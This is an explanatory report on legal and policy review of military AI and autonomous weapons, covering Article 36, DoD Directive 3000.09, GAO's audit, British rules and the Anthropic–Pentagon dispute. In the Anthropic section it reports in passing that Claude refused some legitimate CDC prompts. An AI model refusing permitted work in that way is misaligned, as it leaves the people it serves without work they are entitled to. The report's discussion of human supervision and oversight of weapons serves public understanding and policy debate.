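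A state could reply that "expected" means "planned". It writes instructions and trains soldiers to follow them, so it may assume that they will. Otherwise the reviewer would have to treat every condition as already broken, and conditional approval would be pointless. Soldiers also fire rifles by accident every year, and no one concludes that rifles should fail a weapons review. Before a weapon enters service, there may also be little evidence of the mistakes crews will make.

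The comparison with rifles is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer can treat a mistake as expected use without having to reject the weapon. Article 36 also covers weapons whose use would be prohibited in only some circumstances, and the remedy could be better training or the rain lock. The lack of evidence is a more serious objection, but only until crews start using the drone in trials. If they fly it in rain on 3 of 20 trial flights, the state can hardly call this unexpected. The state can reasonably leave out a mistake that a lawyer has merely imagined, such as a crew confusing the drone with a different model.

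The argument therefore holds only for accidental misuse that a state has evidence to expect, not for every conceivable mistake. Martin Hagström, a technical expert at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, made a related point at a 2018 meeting on the sidelines of UN talks. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), he said that autonomous systems become unpredictable outside the context for which engineers designed them, and that operators' competence matters to the legal review. But neither Article 36 nor the guide expressly requires reviewers to consider accidental misuse, and a state that prefers the narrower reading can find support in the text.

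### Which states conduct reviews

More than 170 states have joined the protocol and must therefore review new weapons, but far fewer are known to do so. Buchan, writing in 2026, cites a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths that put the number worldwide at fewer than 20. The true number may be higher, because governments often keep reviews secret and some may conduct them without saying so.

The United States and Israel review weapons as a matter of policy but do not accept that Article 36 binds them. The United States has said that it does not regard the article as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. Israel praises reviews but has not called them a customary duty. Buchan sees this as a problem for the argument that the duty is customary, since these are the only two states outside the treaty known to conduct reviews.

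They may still have to review weapons on a second legal basis. Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Buchan, Goussac and Liivoja all argue that a state cannot meet this obligation if it fields a weapon without first checking whether its forces can use it lawfully.

Buchan warns against treating the duties under Common Article 1 and Article 36 as identical. On his reading, Common Article 1 requires a review only before fielding, and only against humanitarian law, whereas Article 36 applies from when a state first studies a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state. Goussac and Liivoja stress that Common Article 1 is not confined to a "weapon, means or method of warfare", or to the period before use, so it offers a better basis for reviewing headquarters software or a model that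 changes after fielding. But Common Article 1 does not mention reviews, so a state could claim to have met it in some other way, such as by giving commanders legal advice before each attack.

### Whether decision-support systems need a review

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and the omission matters most for software that recommends targets. Such software does not injure anyone by itself, because a person decides whether to attack and another machine delivers the explosive.

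The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, according to Buchan. A 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and those components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. By that definition, a missile needs a review, but the headquarters software that proposed its target probably does not.

Other lawyers rely on the wider term "means of warfare". One common definition covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan concludes that this includes software that helps people identify targets, such as Lavender and Gospel, even when a human makes the final decision. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, whom he cites, also treat such decision-support systems as means of warfare. Klonowska also concludes that states must review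 these systems, but her reason is that they are at least methods of warfare, whether or not they are means.

The dispute is about how direct the impact has to be. Weather forecasts and translation software also help an army attack, and no legal office could review everything that does. Buchan proposes looking at the role a tool plays, but that role can change quickly. A general-purpose language model might summarise fuel reports in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon.

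In an article for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja support an approach that suits such software better. The state asks what a tool does and whether international law regulates that function, rather than whether the tool is a "means". Using a model to rank targets would trigger a review, but using it to summarise fuel reports would not. The drawback is that someone has to track what each unit uses the model for.

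A narrow definition of "weapon" can leave targeting software unreviewed. The first lawyer to ask about the software's error rate may then be the adviser in a headquarters, when an attack is about to begin. The American senior review would not fill that gap, since it covers only certain autonomous weapons.

### Whether reviews are enough

Goussac and Liivoja call reviews essential, partly because the law requires them and partly because military AI, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, has no international verification system. States can give one another some reassurance by explaining how they conduct reviews, without revealing the results.

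They give four reasons why AI makes these reviews less effective. First, AI is unreliable and difficult to test. Second, militaries can use it in many ways, some of which may involve human rights law or the law on when a state may use force in self-defence. Third, developers keep updating their models, while a review ordinarily takes place at a fixed point. Fourth, companies hold much of the technical evidence, and trade secrets, fear of liability or classification may keep it from the reviewer.

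Better procedures could ease all four problems, but Goussac and Liivoja think a deeper one would remain. A reviewer applies existing law and cannot settle what the law should be. If states disagree about how much human involvement an attack requires, a national legal office cannot resolve the disagreement.

Buchan is more optimistic about what a review can do. He regards it as a way to tell commanders how to use a complicated tool lawfully. If engineers cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer can restrict it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require constant human control, or reject it. This approach depends on the guidance reaching the people who need it. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting, where several participants saw a need to ensure that users and their legal advisers understood the conditions for which a weapon had been reviewed.

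The ICRC wants new treaty rules as well. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and expects this ban to cover many weapons that use machine learning and some swarms. A second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and how many times they strike.

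The ICRC accepts that a rigorous review under existing law should already produce many of these limits. It argues for a treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires, so two competent reviewers could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions. A treaty would narrow that disagreement but not end it, because reviewers would still have to decide when a weapon's effects were "sufficiently" predictable. For the invented drone, they would have to decide this from the same 600 trials.

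Campaigners want to go further on decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensured, among other things, that systems were predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and that people could keep up with their speed and scale. Guyot and Moyes (2026) make a similar demand in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36. The Human Rights Watch briefing leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the organisation seeks a separate treaty.

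Human Rights Watch's main argument is that armies are adopting AI faster than testers can evaluate it, so neither the reviewing lawyer nor the commander has adequate information. Withdrawing a faulty system later, it argues, is no remedy for people the system has already helped to kill. Testing is indeed weak, but a moratorium on every AI system would stop the use of well-tested tools along with untested ones, and the briefing does not show that analysts working without AI would make fewer mistakes. Guyot and Moyes answer that claims of benefits for civilians are hypothetical, whereas the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

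Some governments put more trust in existing law and national reviews. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviewing new weapons was "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes a US statement that describes at least two stages of legal review. Lawyers first ask whether the law forbids a new weapon outright, and then always review specific operations that use it. On this view, a weapons review doesn't have to anticipate every circumstance, because a lawyer will review each operation when its circumstances are known.

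This is a fair reply to the complaint that a review comes too early, but a much less convincing reason to rely on reviews worldwide, since fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. The second lawyer also needs to know how the tool behaves in the conditions of that operation, and for many AI tools nobody has tested this.

The two sides met again in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 parties to the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,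 Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the parties will keep talking until 2028.

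## How officials approve autonomous weapons

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so each government decides which ones its forces may have. In the United States, a weapons review determines whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, and a separate senior review determines whether the Department of Defense should develop and field it. The rules for the senior review are in the department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive is policy, not law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

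### Which weapons need a senior review

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not. Software can find, track and rank the tanks and time the shot, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator decides which ones to attack.

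By this test, the hypothetical drone that hunts self-propelled guns is autonomous. A missile that locks on to its target after launch is harder to classify because its category depends on how the crew uses it. It counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that its sensor will find only the target they chose. If the crew fires the same missile into an area without choosing a target, they are using it as an autonomous weapon. Commanders must not allow this without the necessary approval, but the missile may have no built-in safeguard to prevent it.

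Four kinds of weapon do not need a senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only equipment
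- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

An autonomous weapon is "supervised" if an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one tank that the crew chose | No | An operator selected the target |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised local defence against equipment |
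| Drone that attacks any self-propelled gun it finds | Yes | The weapon selects the targets |
| Base-defence gun that selects and fires at approaching people | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets | No | It is not itself a weapon system |

Exempt weapons must still go through testing and a weapons review. Staff must also record the reason for each exemption before development and again before fielding.

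The directive does not cover some systems, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and mines. It also applies only to weapon systems, which excludes most decision-support software. The news outlet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes language models that help troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran. Such a model can influence hundreds of strikes without needing a senior review.

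### What officials must verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before fielding, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who replaces the research under secretary. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them. The directive sets no deadline for a decision.

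Formal development starts after early design work, so engineers can experiment before they seek approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whatever acquisition route the service used. DOT&E staff told GAO that a service may avoid certain tests by using the faster middle-tier route. That route does not exempt the service from the senior review.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
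|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls and the training allow this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability and effectiveness in those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
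| Corrections | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Training | No separate requirement | Operators and commanders have adequate training and procedures, and use them |
| Controls | No separate requirement | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

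Before development, officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input.

Officials therefore base the first approval mostly on designs and plans, and the second on results. The makers of the drone could pass the first stage with a plan to test it in snow. At the second stage, officials would see that nobody had run those tests, and could refuse approval or ask for more testing. They should also ask how the drone responds to an enemy's inflatable decoys, because its testers recorded only how often it mistook civilian vehicles for guns.

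The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires testing to "a sufficient standard", given the harm an unintended attack could do. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work towards minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without them, officials have to judge for themselves how much risk is tolerable, as reviewing lawyers do.

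The senior review covers accidental misuse more fully than a weapons review does. The directive lists human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure. A mistake by a drone crew caught in the rain clearly falls within that list, but a reviewing lawyer could argue that Article 36 does not require anyone to consider it. The requirements for training, understandable controls and monitoring also address how people will use the weapon. But the officials rely on the same test reports as the lawyers.

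Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or for a particular function, must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, operator training and approval. For example, if a drone was approved without being tested in snow, the approval does not cover sending it into a snowy valley.

### Human judgement without a "human in the loop"

Directive 3000.09 allows weapons with a person in, on or out of the loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only targets that the person selected, "on the loop" when the person supervises the weapon and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The directive requires a senior review for many weapons of the last two kinds.

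US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when, how and why to use it. The briefing also says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the task.

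A department official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. That may describe how forces operate, but the directive does not require it. If it did, the senior review would have little purpose, since it exists mainly for weapons that can select targets without an operator.

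The flexible wording is useful because a sailor can't approve every shot when twenty missiles are approaching a ship, and a rule that required this could get the crew killed. But it also lets officials call very different amounts of human involvement "appropriate". For the drone, the word might mean that the commander reviews images of the search area just before launch, or only that the commander signed an order the previous evening.

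### The waiver and the public record

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four officials who take part in the two approvals can request a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or specify when a waiver expires.

The waiver covers both approvals and the list of things officials must verify, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review for the drone, the army would still have to test it in realistic conditions, but the three senior officials would not have to confirm that it had done so. The waiver removes a safeguard against poor or unfinished testing at a time when commanders are under pressure to field the weapon.

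The public does not know how often officials have used the review, how many weapons they have rejected, or how long a decision takes. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. By March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

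A law for fiscal year 2025 requires the department to report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. The reports and notices could show members whether waivers remain the exception, but the reporting requirement does not oblige the department to publish anything.

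### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It ordered agencies to end certain contracts with AI companies that limit government use, and told the Defense Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the secretary must then review the directive every year so that it keeps pace with the technology.

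The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026, there was no public report that the department had issued the update, and the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. It is unclear whether the department has finished the work or what it intends to change. Under a law for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

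CSIS proposes that the department treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Officials might then have to approve headquarters software that does not currently go through the senior review. It would be hard to decide how much of a headquarters network to count as a weapon system. A program that orders an attack would clearly qualify, but one that merges two radar maps might not.

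Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date six months after the department wrote it, which is a good argument for yearly reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would change the policy too fast without thinking through the consequences. He wrote to Hegseth to ask what the update would consider, and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article.

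Michael Horowitz, a former defence official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first when it deploys weapons. Armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that work, but soldiers notice some failures more readily than others. They will soon complain about a drone that misses enemy guns, but may never learn that it destroyed a tractor 20 kilometres away.

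### The 2026 defence bill

Putting the existing review process into law would make it harder for a future secretary to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in June 2026, along with criteria for testing, in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

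The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a wrongful strike, investigators could use those records to find out whether the sensor misread a vehicle or the target profile was wrong.

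The department would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help reveal faults that testing before use misses. A rare fault might not appear in 300 trials but might appear after 30,000 flights, and if each unit kept its reports to itself, nobody might notice the pattern. Another provision would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

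DOT&E, the independent test office, would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. According to Liang, the department's budget request for the year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, in addition to the staff cuts of 2025. Congress could therefore give the office a new legal duty that it lacks the staff to carry out.

Much of the Senate language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. In the same draft, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the senators evidently thought the review was compatible with rapid adoption. The House committee wrote a shorter version that gave the department more discretion, telling it to update the directive and take many of the same issues into account.

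The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on that version and its own, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber released a version that day. The 8 December House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. The Senate provisions on human judgement and senior review come from the June draft, and negotiators were free to change or drop them.

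### What officials told GAO about ten AI projects

Before senior officials approve fielding an AI-enabled weapon, they must verify that its use will be consistent with the department's strategy for "responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department was carrying out that approach.

Six tenets from a 2021 memo guide this work, calling for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the memo shows what the department wants done but is not a formal instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

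GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the armed services except the Coast Guard, which belongs to another department. An official from each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, and four said they had not. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven said someone would.

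More encouragingly, all ten components said they had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the website Bot Mutiny, also reports some of the obstacles officials described. The Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force found that it could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

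The office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four components said they had run into problems during that gap which collaboration could have helped to solve. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

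GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

The survey cannot show how common these problems are. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO asked about fewer than 3% of them. GAO warned that the results do not generalise to the whole department. Even if it had chosen the ten projects at random, finding problems in three would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

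The survey answers can also be misread. A team may have identified risks because it did its job well, or found none because it didn't look. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may be unaware of a colleague's plan for it. Some of the projects were at an early stage and some were not weapons, so we cannot tell from the survey whether anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The officials answered months before Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, so their answers cannot be used to judge its effects.

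Although the survey was small, it is enough to show that some officials responsible for military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor those projects, and that some projects had requirements which, by the officials' own account, did not match the tenets. The figures for staff and unfinished tasks describe the office itself, so they do not depend on the sample. They matter more for the senior review than the survey answers do, because officials have to check a weapon against a strategy that the department has only partly carried out.

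### The British approach

Britain puts less weight on the distinction between weapons and other AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, which apply to AI across defence, including software that only advises people. They cover a system from planning to disposal. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer who answers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as well as technical ones. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it.

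The British rules would therefore cover headquarters software that ranks targets, although in the United States it would probably need neither a weapons review nor a senior review. The advantage of the American process is that the same senior officials must review every autonomous weapon that isn't exempt. The British process depends more on the project team judging the risk correctly at the start. A team that thinks its target-ranking tool only sorts data might rate the risk too low, and then no senior official would review it.

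British policy on human control is also flexible. The ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it has not set one level of involvement for every weapon. Neither country requires a person to approve every attack.

### Whether approval should be faster

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the impacts of AI not behaving exactly as its users intend. He was talking about military AI in general, but the argument applies to the senior review if the review delays a useful weapon.

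The department has since made faster adoption of autonomous weapons one of its main aims. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command that will combine the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. More drone programmes could mean that more weapons need the three officials' approval.

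Delays in approving a weapon can lead to deaths. Some troops under shelling may die while officials read test reports on a drone that could destroy the guns firing at them. Civilians could also be harmed if the older weapons that forces use in the meantime are less accurate. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

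A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Suppose the review delays a weapon by m months, and each month without the weapon costs L lives. Suppose also that the review has a probability q of catching a fault that would otherwise kill H people. The review saves lives on balance if

q × H > m × L

If each month of delay leads to two deaths, a three-month review leads to six. If a fault that the review might catch would kill 40 people, the review needs more than a 15% chance of catching it to be worth the delay. With a two-week delay, a 2.5% chance would be enough. If officials can do their work while testers finish theirs, the review might cause no delay.

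Hegseth claims that the right-hand side is usually larger. That may be true for some weapons, but the department has not published how long senior reviews take or how many faults they catch, so outsiders cannot check the claim and supporters of the review cannot prove the opposite. The calculation also leaves out the law. A weapon that cannot tell a gun from a tractor well enough to satisfy the rule of distinction is unlawful even if it would save soldiers' lives.

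The exemptions already cover some of the most urgent cases. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for weapons that destroy drones. But a supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a base is normally exempt from the senior review, so if it arrives late, the cause is more likely to be purchasing rules, testing or some other approval. Commanders who cannot wait for approval of an attack drone that is not exempt can seek a waiver.

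Supporters of faster approval could reasonably object that the department's second-highest official must grant a waiver, which is too slow when dozens of drone designs are competing for approval. However, officials do not have to review each drone, or each new version that stays within what they approved before. They could also speed up reviews by setting themselves a deadline or adding staff to the working group.

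Some critics think the existing process is already too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, but accepted that it showed the department was serious about having a process. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers are concerned that the department put AI adoption ahead of effective governance, and that this may have led to faulty operations. The lawmakers wrote to request an investigation, so their letter does not show that a faster or slower approval would have changed the outcome.

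Careful checks can also speed up adoption. According to GAO, the department's 2022 strategy presents responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and get tools into use sooner. Soldiers who don't trust a drone may not use it, and a single strike on a school bus could ground every drone of that type for months.

A faster review is much easier to justify than no review. Officials could read test results as they arrive, decide within a fixed number of weeks and reserve waivers for real emergencies. Skipping a question such as whether a drone has been tested in snow would save less time, because the crew would then have to find out how it performs there.

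## Supplier limits and the "any lawful use" standard

The company that supplies a tool's software may forbid some uses even after the tool has passed its tests, weapons review and senior review. AI vendors commonly have usage policies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

A supplier can write a limit into the contract or train the model to refuse certain requests. A contract term works only if the customer obeys it, because the software will still do the forbidden task, whereas a built-in refusal works even if the user has never read the contract.

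A reviewing lawyer asks whether the law permits a use, but a supplier can bar a lawful use because the tool is too unreliable for it. Suppose a model plans supply routes well, but after several hours starts to confuse reopened roads with roads that are still mined. No rule of war forbids an army to send its own lorries down a dangerous road, so a lawyer might not object. The company may have seen the fault in thousands of test runs, and could exclude the task from the contract. It could also exclude a task because its executives think it immoral, and the contract might not show which reason applied.

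### How Anthropic restricts Claude

Since 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of language models made by the American company Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

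The version for national security users, Claude Gov, has weaker controls. Its monitoring software cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores or the users' prompts. The usage policy for the Department of Defense allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that policy.

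Refusals have sometimes obstructed legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to arrange suitable access.

### From the January instruction to the March designation

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions as part of a new deployment. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

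Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the proposals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that they came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that in making them Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

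Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend reported in April that the government had backed away from this wider ban in court and that the ban had no legal effect.

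Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two rulings

The department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions in their final rulings.

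| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the department's motive | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
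| View of the risk | The record gave no sound basis for fearing sabotage | Built-in restrictions and a dispute over an operation left doubt about whether Claude would perform |

The difference in the laws explains part of this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The majority held that under the 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

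The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

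### The contract terms in NSPM-11

While the cases were under way, Trump turned the department's position into policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered Directive 3000.09 to be rewritten, directs agencies to ensure through contract clauses that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* adds the words "without prior approval", so a supplier could presumably still deliver an update the government had approved.

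This clause deals with technical control, so it would forbid a remote off-switch, but it is less clear whether it forbids a contractual promise that the supplier has no means of enforcing. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum's separate order to end contracts applies to companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies.

Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that the dispute raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The clause gives control to the government, but leaves open whether the supplier, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on lawful use. Nguyen thinks Congress should.

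NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" as well as lawful. It gave agencies 120 days to develop standard testing methods. Lawfulness therefore does not guarantee reliability under the administration's own policy.

### The dispute over authority

The Department of Defense has a strong case that private executives should not direct military operations. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. If several companies set their own rules, an officer might also have to check a different list of forbidden tasks for each program in a headquarters.

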